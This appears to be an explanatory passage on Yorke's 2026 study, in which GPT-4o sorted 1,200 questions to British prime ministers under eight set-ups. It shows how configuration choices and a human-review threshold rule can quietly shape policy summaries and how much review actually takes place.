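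Software can shape a decision before anybody makes it. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an old language model, to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, with eight reasonable versions of the set-up. All eight agreed with human coders 68% to 70% of the time, but they disagreed among themselves about 24% of the questions, and three of them reversed the order of the two most common topics. The British government is developing a similar tool for responses to public consultations. A minister who reads its summary and then decides has kept formal authority, but an engineer's choice of settings may have determined which complaint ranked first.

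Yorke also applied the same human review rule to all eight versions, sending an answer to a person whenever the model's score fell below a fixed threshold. The rule flagged 0.9% of answers in one version and 41% in another. Part of the gap arose because, in some versions, the procedure could read the score before the model had reached its final answer. An office could easily make the same mistake. Out of 1,200 cases, its staff would review about 11 under one version and about 490 under the other, yet both could truthfully be listed in the register as having human review.
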